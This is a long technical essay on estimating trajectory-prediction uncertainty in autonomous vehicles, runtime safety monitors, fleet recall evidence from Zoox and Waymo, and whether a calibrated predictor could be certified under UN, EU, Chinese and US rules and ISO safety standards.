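Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in a model's training rather than from the different things drivers might do. The usual way to estimate it is to compare several forecasts of the same scene. A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks, while Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random parts switched off. If the forecasts disagree, the vehicle should rely on them less.

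Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, compared both methods, with five forecasts each, to a cheaper one. They added a small second network that reads the predictor's internal features and its predicted path, and learns to estimate the error in metres. Training it leaves the predictor unchanged. They trained on recordings of a junction in China and also tested on one in Bulgaria. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the forecasts perfectly by average error, and 0 means that it did no better than chance:

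| Method | Same junction | New junction | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network | 0.92 | 0.76 | 11 ms |
| Deep ensemble | 0.89 | 0.74 | 37 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.87 | 0.69 | 37 ms |

All three got worse at the new junction, where a vehicle would need the warning most. The score measures only ranking, so it does not give rates of missed failures or false alarms, and the researchers left the vehicle's response to future work. The second network also evaluates a single predicted path, not a set of modes. Ensembles have a further weakness at the driveway. If all five networks have learned from the same recordings that creeping cars pull out, they will agree on a wrong prediction.

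### Falling back on a simpler forecast

Ullrich and colleagues did test a response. Their method, TrustMHE, shifts the planner's trust from the learned predictor to a constant-velocity forecast when the learned one has recently done badly:

traffic cost = ω × cost under the learned forecast + (1 − ω) × cost under the constant-velocity forecast

The weight ω depends on d, the average distance in metres between road users' recent forecast and actual positions, with each mode weighted by its probability. Apart from some smoothing over time, ω = 2 / (1 + eᵈ), so it is 1 when d is zero and 0.54 when d is 1 metre. TrustMHE uses forecast errors instead of checking whether the input resembles the training data, because a predictor may handle an unfamiliar input well.

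In three simulated scenarios, the average number of crashes per run fell from 1.74 to 1.06, and the share of runs without a crash rose from 36 to 51 per cent. The vehicle made about as much progress as before. Ullrich and colleagues do not report rates of missed failures or false alarms, or results for the constant-velocity forecast alone. That forecast might have done just as well, since simple forecasts beat some learned predictors in closed-loop tests by Tran and colleagues.

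A constant-velocity forecast suits the driveway car once it has stopped, because it predicts that the car will stay where it is. But the method averages the error over all road users and modes. With ten road users and six modes each, an error of 4 metres on one road user and none on the other nine lowers ω only to about 0.97 as the formula is written, which would hardly affect the planner.

### Checking rules and planned paths

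Lindemann and colleagues' monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule, such as "stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre". They express the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language that gives a margin, which is positive when the vehicle keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. The monitor predicts the vehicle's path, calculates the margin, and subtracts a conformal allowance for how much past predictions overestimated it. If the result is still positive, the rule will hold with, for example, 95 per cent probability. Otherwise the monitor can warn of a possible violation.

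Lindemann and colleagues tested their monitor on two lane-keeping controllers in the CARLA simulator, with 200 calibration drives and 100 test drives for each. The monitor cleared at most one test drive that went on to break the rule with the first controller, and no such drive with the second. These figures don't measure false alarms, since a monitor that never cleared a drive would get a perfect score. The tests covered only the vehicle's own steering. A rule about the gap to a car at a driveway would depend on forecasts of that car, and the calibration drives would have to include such cars. They suggest that the vehicle could change its plan in response to a warning, but did not test this.

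*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that needs no trajectory forecast. It draws the planned path on the front camera image and asks a vision-language model whether the path is safe. The models' answers alone were poor, with Qwen flagging only 4.6 per cent of the paths that led to a collision and Cosmos 39.1 per cent. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state and calibrated "safe" and "unsafe" separately, giving more weight to calibration images that resembled the current scene. The monitor raises an alarm whenever it can't rule out "unsafe".

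On 15,321 simulated images from new scenarios, with a target of at most 10 per cent missed, the results were:

| Model | Missed unsafe paths | False alarms on safe paths | Both answers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 51.8% | 37.6% |
| Cosmos | 11.6% | 44.5% | 33.6% |

Weighting by scene halved Qwen's misses but nearly doubled its false alarms. Without it, Qwen missed 22.5 per cent of unsafe paths and raised false alarms on 27.7 per cent of safe ones. Marques and colleagues acknowledge that successive images from one drive are related, which breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. They suggest that an ambiguous verdict could trigger a different recovery from a clear "unsafe", but they tested neither recovery.

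With false alarms this frequent, the first response to an alarm has to be mild. The planner could ease off the accelerator, delay a lane change, and leave room for every predicted mode, however unlikely. Slowing from 20 to 18 m/s shortens the distance needed to stop at 8 m/s² from 25 to about 20 metres. The planner should brake hard only if there is a second sign of danger, such as a short time to collision. Because the monitor changes how the vehicle drives, the team has to validate the vehicle with the monitor switched on.

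### Logging surprises

Monitors in the vehicle must judge an event in a fraction of a second, but engineers can study a recording of it for weeks. The most useful events to store are those in which a road user's true path left the predicted region. A vehicle that forecasts the paths of ten road users ten times a second makes 360,000 forecasts an hour, and 95 per cent regions will by design miss about 18,000 of them. Counting each encounter once and using 99.9 per cent regions reduces the number to store.

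A monitor raises fewer alarms if it flags only the surprises that affect the vehicle's plan. Farid and colleagues ran such a monitor on 3,890 forecasts from human-driven trips, none of which ended in a collision. It flagged about 6 per cent of the forecasts, while a detector of improbable movements flagged 58.5 per cent. One of the flagged cases was a pedestrian at a crossing whom the predictor expected to stand still but who moved quickly towards the vehicle.

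A log of surprises contains only failures, so it can't show how often the predictor is right. The vehicles should also store a random sample of each scenario class, chosen when the forecast is made, so that engineers can track calibration by class over time. Suppose a fleet meets 400 cars edging out of driveways each month, and the predictor's probabilities for "stops" add up to 40. About 40 cars should then stop, give or take 6 by chance. If 70 stop, something is wrong. If the true rate has risen from 10 to 12 per cent, about 48 will stop, which one month of data can't distinguish from chance. Detecting that change takes roughly 900 encounters, or more than two months.

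This check gives earlier warning than counting badly wrong predictions because every encounter adds information. If badly wrong predictions occurred at the limit of one in 1,000, the same fleet would have only one every two and a half months.

When a new kind of failure appears, engineers first replay it with corrected object positions to see whether perception or prediction caused it. If prediction did, they search the logs for similar encounters and split them by location into tuning and verification sets. They add the original case to a set of tests that every later version must pass. Then they retrain the predictor and repeat verification and validation.

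### The Zoox repair

The recall filing by Zoox shows how quickly a company can go through this loop after a crash:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 April | The robotaxi crashes, and Zoox pauses all driverless vehicles |
| 10 April | Simulation and analysis place the fault above 40 mph, and service resumes on slower roads |
| 11 April | Zoox confirms the root cause, writes an update and begins testing it |
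| 13 April | Zoox reports the crash to NHTSA |
| 15 April | The update passes the company's safety clearance |
| 16–17 April | Zoox releases the update to all vehicles on public roads and resumes full service |
| 23 April | The safety committee holds its second meeting on the fault |
| 1 May | Zoox files the recall |

Restricting the whole fleet to slower roads worked as a fallback. It removed the danger a day before Zoox confirmed the cause, and it required knowing only the speed at which the fault appeared.

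The update took four days from root cause to clearance. If Zoox had needed 3,000 driveway encounters, as in the invented example, and had met them only by chance, each of its 270 vehicles would have had to drive about 2,800 miles a day. The evidence must have come mostly from simulation, perhaps with recorded encounters. The filing omits the number of test runs, the pass criterion, and whether the update changed the predictor, the planner or both.

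In recall filing 26E035, Waymo (2026) describes a similar sequence of events for problems around construction zones. A company committee restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

### Did the fix work?

Clearing a fix for release is a forecast that it will work, which only driving on the road can confirm. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA asked whether Waymo's update for school buses had worked. The fault was in the decision to move off, not in prediction, but the same question applies to any repaired component.

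Waymo told NHTSA that all affected vehicles had the update by 17 November 2025. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on 5 November that updates were in place. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two more Austin incidents, from 12 and 14 January 2026.

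On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the agency's document, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the school bus incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The total is redacted in the public version. NHTSA will assess whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but the query is not a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

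The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. There were about three months of school before 17 November 2025 and about eight between then and the query. If the fleet met buses at a steady rate, an update that cut violations by 60 per cent would still leave slightly more of them after it than before. A fair test needs the number of stopped school buses that the vehicles met in each period. The repair was still incomplete, because in each later incident a vehicle passed a bus when it should have waited.

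The rarer a fault is, the longer it takes to tell whether a fix has worked. Austin ISD counted 1.5 violations a week. Two weeks of normal service without a violation would be good evidence of an improvement, because at the old rate that would happen by chance only 5 per cent of the time. The Zoox filing mentions one crash in more than eight months of driving with the affected software. If that was the typical rate, the same fleet would have to drive for about two years without a repeat to provide equally good evidence. Engineers can't wait that long, so they have to track earlier warning signs, such as the calibration of driveway forecasts and the number of late, hard stops. They should also check whether needless braking has increased elsewhere.

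### Fleet crash rates

The broadest field evidence comes from comparing crash rates. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published such a comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It uses the reports that companies must file on crashes involving automation. To allow comparison with police-reported crashes of human drivers, the researchers counted only crashes for which, judging from the description, a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40 per cent less often.

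This is good evidence about the whole vehicle on the roads where Waymo runs it, but weak evidence about the predictor. A low crash rate combines the effects of sensors, planning, braking and the choice of roads, and a strong component can make up for a weak one. For example, a fleet 68 per cent below the US rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles mentioned earlier would have about 61. If the driveway fault caused ten crashes per 100 million miles instead of the one allowed, the total would rise to 70, still 63 per cent below the rate for human drivers. Over 100 million miles, chance alone moves a count of 61 by about 8 either way, so the crash statistics would probably not reveal that the predictor was at ten times its limit.

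Crash rates don't reflect faults that cause no crash, such as passing a school bus illegally without hitting anyone. Breaking the rates down by type of crash helps a little. For example, if the rate at which other drivers hit the vehicle from behind increases, a new predictor or monitor could be making it brake without cause. But Teoh and colleagues warn that reading each report by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow.

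## Whether a well-calibrated predictor can be certified

A company that has tuned, checked, verified and validated its predictor will want a certificate for it, or at least an argument that would earn one. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Engineers calibrated the predictor on corner cases.
2. They verified it against its specification.
3. They validated it on separate data.
4. A predictor that has passed these steps is safe enough for use in a stated domain.
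5. An authority may therefore certify it for that domain.

The fourth premise often goes unstated, although the conclusion depends on it.

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) come close to arguing this way about another learned component, the neural network that detects pedestrians in the emergency-braking system SMIRK. They claim to "demonstrate sufficient evidence for ML in SMIRK". For predictors, the three-layer test by Liu, Wang and colleagues requires good scores in every layer before safety-critical use. But Borg and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Willers and others, who hold that accuracy metrics cannot determine safety and that there is no settled way to decide when a safety argument has sufficiently addressed a concern.

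The premises also prove little if "calibrated" only means fine-tuned on rare cases and "validated" only means scored on unseen recordings. The argument requires probabilities that are calibrated in each scenario class, and closed-loop driving tests.

### Who approves what in December 2026

No major set of rules provides for certifying a trajectory predictor on its own. The major rules apply to whole vehicles or to the automated driving system, which is all the hardware and software that together do the driving.

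The newest regulation is UN Regulation No. 185, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for in June 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying treaty. The regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. Countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

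The regulation contains few fixed tests. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the regulation relies more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. Draft guidance from July, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, leaves manufacturers to explain how they define the competent and careful driver and does not presume that any one approach is better. A manufacturer would therefore choose its own figure, such as one crash per 100 million miles, and the authority would judge the reasoning behind it.

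A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries outside that system of mutual recognition, including the United States and China. It is not directly binding, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each signatory is expected to start adopting some or all of it into national law or explain in writing why it cannot. The regulation defines an automated driving system as one capable of "continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task" (quoted in a supplier's commentary, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, 2026), and a predictor performs only part of that task.

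On 30 July 2026, China published GB 44721-2026, a standard for Level 3 systems, in which a driver must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their operating domain. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2027 and makes a voluntary 2024 standard binding. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft UN text and add more detailed provisions. In March, IGARR's *China* (2026) described an assessment that combines a review of the driving system's safety case with conformity tests of that system.

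In the European Union, an authority approves a type of product before the manufacturer may sell it. Under the framework regulation of the European Union (2024), an authority can approve a vehicle, a system, a component or a separate technical unit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the requirements for the driving system of self-driving vehicles. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, each vehicle type approved under the small-series scheme is limited to 1,500 registrations a year. An amendment in March 2026 lifted the limit for automated valet parking first, so a robotaxi driving at 45 mph would still be subject to it.

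American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) examined how 81 of those standards apply to new designs, especially automated ones. Inside Global Tech found no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. Since July, NHTSA has been collecting comments on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. Zoox did not need NHTSA's approval for its predictor before the Las Vegas crash or for the repaired software after it.

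| Rules | What they cover | Who certifies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Vehicle type, with regard to its driving system | National approval authority | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driving system of a fully automated vehicle | National approval authority | In force, with a cap on numbers outside valet parking |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and 4 driving systems | Chinese authorities | Mandatory from July 2027 |
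| US federal standards | Whole vehicle and its equipment | Manufacturer | In force, with no rule specific to automated driving |

### Could an authority approve the predictor by itself?

European law has a category for components. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, classes a device as a component if it fits any vehicle, and as a separate technical unit if the applicant must declare the vehicle it is for. In both cases a testing body checks a sample against written requirements, but no such requirements exist for predictors.

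Regulators have started to discuss approving parts, though larger ones than a predictor. An October 2026 paper from the UK and its approval authority, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers approving a whole driving system as a separate technical unit under Regulation No. 185. Tyres, glazing and lighting already have such approvals. A supplier would gain an independent audit and avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle model. The paper also lists drawbacks: the requirements are difficult to split between supplier and vehicle maker, one may withhold information from the other, and legal responsibility is unclear. It still proposes validating the system in vehicles.

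These difficulties would be worse for a predictor, because the harm from a forecasting error depends on what the planner does next, whereas a tyre's grip can be measured on a test rig and hardly depends on who fits it. Component approval may also have to be narrow. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* describes a draft concept for the UN's cyber security regulation that would cover only electronic units that connect to power alone or read data through interfaces already approved. Such a rule would exclude a predictor, which sends data that changes how the vehicle drives.

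A Dutch proposal from the same month would move further away from model testing. It would regulate AI in vehicles by auditing a management system that covers data, development and changes, instead of testing the AI in each product. Japan has asked how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, which may contain no separate predictor to approve.

### Standards that could carry the argument

Five documents could support such an argument, though none of them sets a limit on a predictor's calibration error.

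ISO 26262 would cover a computer fault that corrupts a forecast, while ISO 21448 would cover an overconfident predictor that runs as designed. ISO 21448 also requires a search for unknown hazardous scenarios, which the argument above leaves out. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It requires safety requirements for the learned component, control of its data, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. These three elements could support the claims about tuning and verification.

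Showing that a vehicle with a good predictor is safe requires guidance on the whole system. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. UL 4600, an American standard first issued in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address, including machine learning, and leaves the performance thresholds to the developer. A company could follow all five documents and still have to decide for itself whether 3,000 driveway encounters are enough. Borg and colleagues make a similar point about standards such as ISO 21448, which leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

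### SMIRK's safety case

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detailed instructions for a learned component. Its six stages produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. Engineers first define the component's role in the system and the hazards it can contribute to. They then derive safety requirements for the model, prepare the data, train the model and check it on an internal test set. Next, they verify it on data that had no influence on training. Finally, they put the model into the complete system and test the system in its ODD.

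Borg and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, which runs in a simulator, and published both the software and the safety case. The safety case was large even though they deliberately chose a minimal ODD. They argue that testing the model alone would miss many safety violations, so they tested the detector together with the braking it triggers.

Two of their lessons apply to a predictor. They found that synthetic training data especially limits the value of negative examples, which are scenes with nothing to detect. A driveway simulator has a similar weakness if its ordinary cars are too uniform, because the training data then lacks cars that hesitate as if about to stop but don't. They also found that the formula for choosing between trained models contains essential trade-offs that the whole team must agree on. For the driveway, that formula sets how many needless slowdowns the team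 will accept to avoid one missed stop, and a safety case should state that choice.

A predictor's safety case would also need more than SMIRK's did. AMLAS prescribes three datasets, for development, internal testing and verification, and a predictor needs a fourth to calibrate its probabilities. Its safety case would also have to include evidence of how other drivers respond to the vehicle, which a pedestrian detector's does not need.

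### Supplying a predictor with stated assumptions

Many vehicle makers buy components from suppliers who don't know which vehicle the components will end up in. ISO 26262 allows for this with the "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and develops the part to match them, and the vehicle maker must confirm that the assumptions hold.

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, extend the device to performance errors, using a path planner for German motorways. They assume that the map is always fully accurate, that no vehicle in the planner's own fleet has a trailer or roof rack, and that a complete list of nearby objects arrives every 50 milliseconds. They also assume "a reliable prediction for all of these objects" over the next six seconds, with its uncertainty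 expressed as intervals or boxes.

That last assumption leaves the driveway problem for somebody else to solve. It also cannot be confirmed as written, because "reliable" is not given a number. If the boxes have 95 per cent coverage, the actual position falls outside the box in one forecast in 20, and the vehicle maker has to know whether the planner was designed for that. The predictor's supplier is likely to make the opposite assumption, that the planner copes with unlikely futures. Each part can then appear sound in its own documentation even though no one has dealt with the car that stops.

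The two sets of assumptions therefore have to meet at the same numbers. For the invented driveway predictor, the supplier's list might be:

| Supplier's assumption | What the vehicle maker must confirm |
|---|---|
| The planner leaves room for every future with a probability of 1% or more | The planner's threshold, in the released version |
| One badly wrong prediction in 100 ends in a crash | The rate in replays with this planner and these brakes |
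| Tracked positions are accurate to 3 cm | The tracker's errors, including those that last several frames |
| The vehicle's computer returns 50 forecasts within 0.1 s | Timing on that computer under full load |
| The vehicle drives only on the types of road in the test set | The vehicle's ODD and its routes |

If the vehicle maker's replays show a crash share of 4 per cent, the limit tightens to one in 4,000 and the supplier needs about 12,000 failure-free encounters instead of 2,995. The same predictor with the same test results would be acceptable in one vehicle and unacceptable in another. A certificate for the predictor would have to state these conditions, and would be only as reliable as the vehicle maker's checks.

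### A safety case for the driveway predictor

A safety case for the example could start from this claim: version 7 of the predictor, working with version 12 of the planner, causes at most one crash per 100 million miles in driveway encounters within the ODD. The parts below it, with the same invented numbers as before, might be:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One badly wrong prediction in 1,000 encounters is a strict enough limit | The calculation from the crash limit | One encounter per 1,000 miles, and one crash per 100 badly wrong predictions |
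| The test encounters represent the ODD | Sampling records, with sets split by drive and place | Traffic stays as it was during recording |
| The probabilities are right for driveway cars | A reliability diagram for this class, with confidence intervals | The software recognises driveway cars as such |
| The predictor keeps within the limit | About 6,000 new encounters for each of the two errors, without a failure | The encounters are independent |
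| The vehicle copes when the less likely future occurs | Closed-loop replay, and track tests above 40 mph | Real drivers behave like the simulated ones |
| The claims remain true in service | Monthly calibration counts and a log of surprises | Someone has the authority to restrict or stop the fleet |

An assessor would do best to start with the right-hand column. The figure that most reduces the testing needed, one crash per 100 badly wrong predictions, is in the first row and is supported by simulation. If the simulated drivers behave as the predictor expects, the first and fifth rows share a weakness, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

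The table also covers only one kind of encounter. A complete case needs similar rows for cut-ins, crossings, towed vehicles and every other kind the team has identified, with the allowed crashes divided among them. It also needs a row for kinds the team has not identified.

### One forecast in twenty

Even perfect calibration does not make a predictor safe enough. If a perfectly calibrated predictor gives "pulls out" a probability of 95 per cent, one car in 20 stops instead, on average. In 1,000 such encounters, about 50 cars stop, but the driveway target allows only one badly wrong prediction.

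Whether those 50 count against the target depends on the planner. Under the sample specification, a prediction is badly wrong only if "stops" had a probability below 1 per cent, so all 50 forecasts are acceptable. If the planner nevertheless follows the most probable path, it makes the wrong plan 50 times. With one encounter every 1,000 miles and one crash for every 100 wrong plans, the crash rate is:

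1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/100 = 1 crash per 2 million miles

That is 50 times the limit, from a predictor with no calibration error and no badly wrong predictions.

A planner that leaves room for every future above 1 per cent would avoid this, but the stops it ignores could still be ten times as frequent as the target allows. Lowering the planner's threshold to 0.1 per cent meets the target only if the predictor's very small probabilities are accurate. To show that cars with a stated 0.1 per cent chance of stopping do not stop more often than that, the team needs, by the rule of three, about 3,000 encounters with that forecast and no stops in any of them. If a third of driveway encounters receive that forecast, the team has to collect about 9,000.

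### Corner cases nobody collected

The first premise is about corner cases, but engineers can calibrate a predictor only on the corner cases in their data. A reliability diagram for driveway cases does not show whether the predictor is calibrated for a pickup towed at an angle.

A team can estimate how incomplete its collection is with a method that goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, which counts the types of event seen exactly once. If there are many of these, the collection has probably missed many more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test fleet drives 3 million miles and meets 20 types of unusual encounter exactly once each. The estimated rate of encounters of unseen types is then 20 per 3 million miles, or one every 150,000 miles. If one in 100 of these ended in a crash, unseen types would cause a crash every 15 million miles, more than six times the whole allowance for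 driveways. The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts its encounters, so the team should fix the types before counting. Even so, it is more informative than saying that the test set contains many corner cases.

Stating a domain doesn't remove the problem either, because the manufacturer can control where the vehicle drives but not what other people do there. Conrad and Schildbach's domain includes the condition that all vehicles only drive forward. The pickup in Phoenix was moving backwards behind a tow truck, and the same could happen on a motorway. Such a condition should be listed as an assumption, with evidence of how often it fails and how the automated vehicle responds when it does.

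### What retraining does to the evidence

A certificate applies to a fixed version of a product, but developers keep changing their predictors. Retraining changes every parameter at once, so engineers cannot retest only the part they altered. All earlier test results then describe the old version.

Some of the evidence still applies to a new version of the predictor. How often the vehicle meets driveway cars doesn't depend on the predictor, provided the routes stay the same, and neither does the comparison of simulated drivers with real ones. Recorded encounters not used in tuning also remain usable, so a team can hold back part of its verification set for later versions.

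Approval law handles changes less easily. The Vehicle Certification Agency notes that the documented specification of a system or component forms part of its approval, which works better for a fixed part such as a lamp than for a network that engineers retrain every few weeks. Requiring a new approval for each retrained version would delay urgent repairs, such as the one Zoox cleared in four days. The Dutch proposal would avoid re-approval of model updates by having authorities audit the process that produces them. That would keep repairs fast, but a sound process can still produce a bad version, as Cruise found when a routine release introduced the fault behind its bus collision. The UN group has listed system updates, and thresholds for them, for its next phase of work, which is to run until 2029.

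### Hedging, restricted domains, monitors and staged release

Defenders of the argument can answer these objections by adding protections around the predictor.

The most direct remedy is a planner that hedges. In the replay example, the vehicle could not stop in time from 20 m/s but could do so comfortably from 15 m/s. Covering the last 100 metres before a driveway at the lower speed takes 1.7 seconds longer, plus a little for slowing down and speeding up. At one encounter every 1,000 miles, that delay is negligible, and it makes a wrong forecast harmless. This answers the objection about the one forecast in 20, but the certificate should then cover the predictor and planner together. Hedging fails if the predictor gives "stops" no probability, or if the software doesn't recognise the car as one that might stop.

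Restricting the operating domain reduces both the number of dangerous encounters and their consequences. Zoox did this when it returned to slower roads. European regulators similarly lifted the limit on vehicle numbers first for valet parking, where vehicles move slowly. Restrictions work best when they concern something the vehicle can measure, such as its own speed. However, the operator loses routes and passengers, and the restrictions protect against unknown scenarios only to the extent that those scenarios are less dangerous at low speed.

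Runtime monitors can catch some errors that testing missed, including some of unknown types. But they raise false alarms and leave little time to react, so a safety case can give them only modest credit. That credit should not exceed what is supported by the rate of missed failures measured for the released version.

With a staged release, the manufacturer starts with few vehicles and easy roads and expands as the evidence grows. The planner that follows the most probable path crashes once per 2 million miles. In a first stage of 200,000 miles, it would meet about 200 driveway cars. The predictor would give each a 5 per cent chance of stopping, and about ten would stop. The chance of a crash during the stage is about 10 per cent, while the chance that no car stops, leaving no wrong plan in the logs, is less than one in 10,000. Engineers who read the logs would therefore almost certainly find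 the fault, and probably before anyone was hit.

A staged release is much less effective at catching rare errors. A predictor that is badly wrong in one encounter in 500, twice the allowed rate, has a 67 per cent chance of getting through 200 encounters without such an error. Other road users also share the risk of the early stages without having agreed to it, so the pre-release evidence alone has to justify the first stage. The EU's cap of 1,500 registrations and China's conditional approval of two Level 3 models (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*) are legal measures with an effect similar to a staged release. A manufacturer's safety case should specify what evidence from the road would justify expanding the release, which neither measure does.

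### The form in which the argument holds

The original argument fails because it infers the vehicle's safety from properties of the predictor. It can be repaired by stating what the evidence covers. In the driveway example, the conclusion might be that this version of the predictor, with this version of the planner, keeps crashes in driveway encounters below one per 100 million miles on these roads, at a stated confidence level, as long as the listed assumptions hold. The premises must then include calibration for this class of car, a failure-free test on new encounters, a measured rate of recovery from wrong forecasts, and an allowance for scenarios that nobody has collected.

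An authority could accept evidence that a predictor is well calibrated as one branch of a vehicle's safety case, and Regulation No. 185 and the Chinese standard leave room for this. A separate certificate for the predictor could also make sense between companies, with the supplier vouching for the test results and the vehicle maker for the assumptions. No authority issues such a certificate at present. Other drivers, who would rely on it most, would need the vehicle maker's assurance as much as the supplier's.

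Either document should also state what would invalidate it. Retraining the predictor or changing the planner's threshold would invalidate it until the team has repeated the tests. So would a month in which 70 driveway cars stop when the predicted probabilities of stopping added up to 40.
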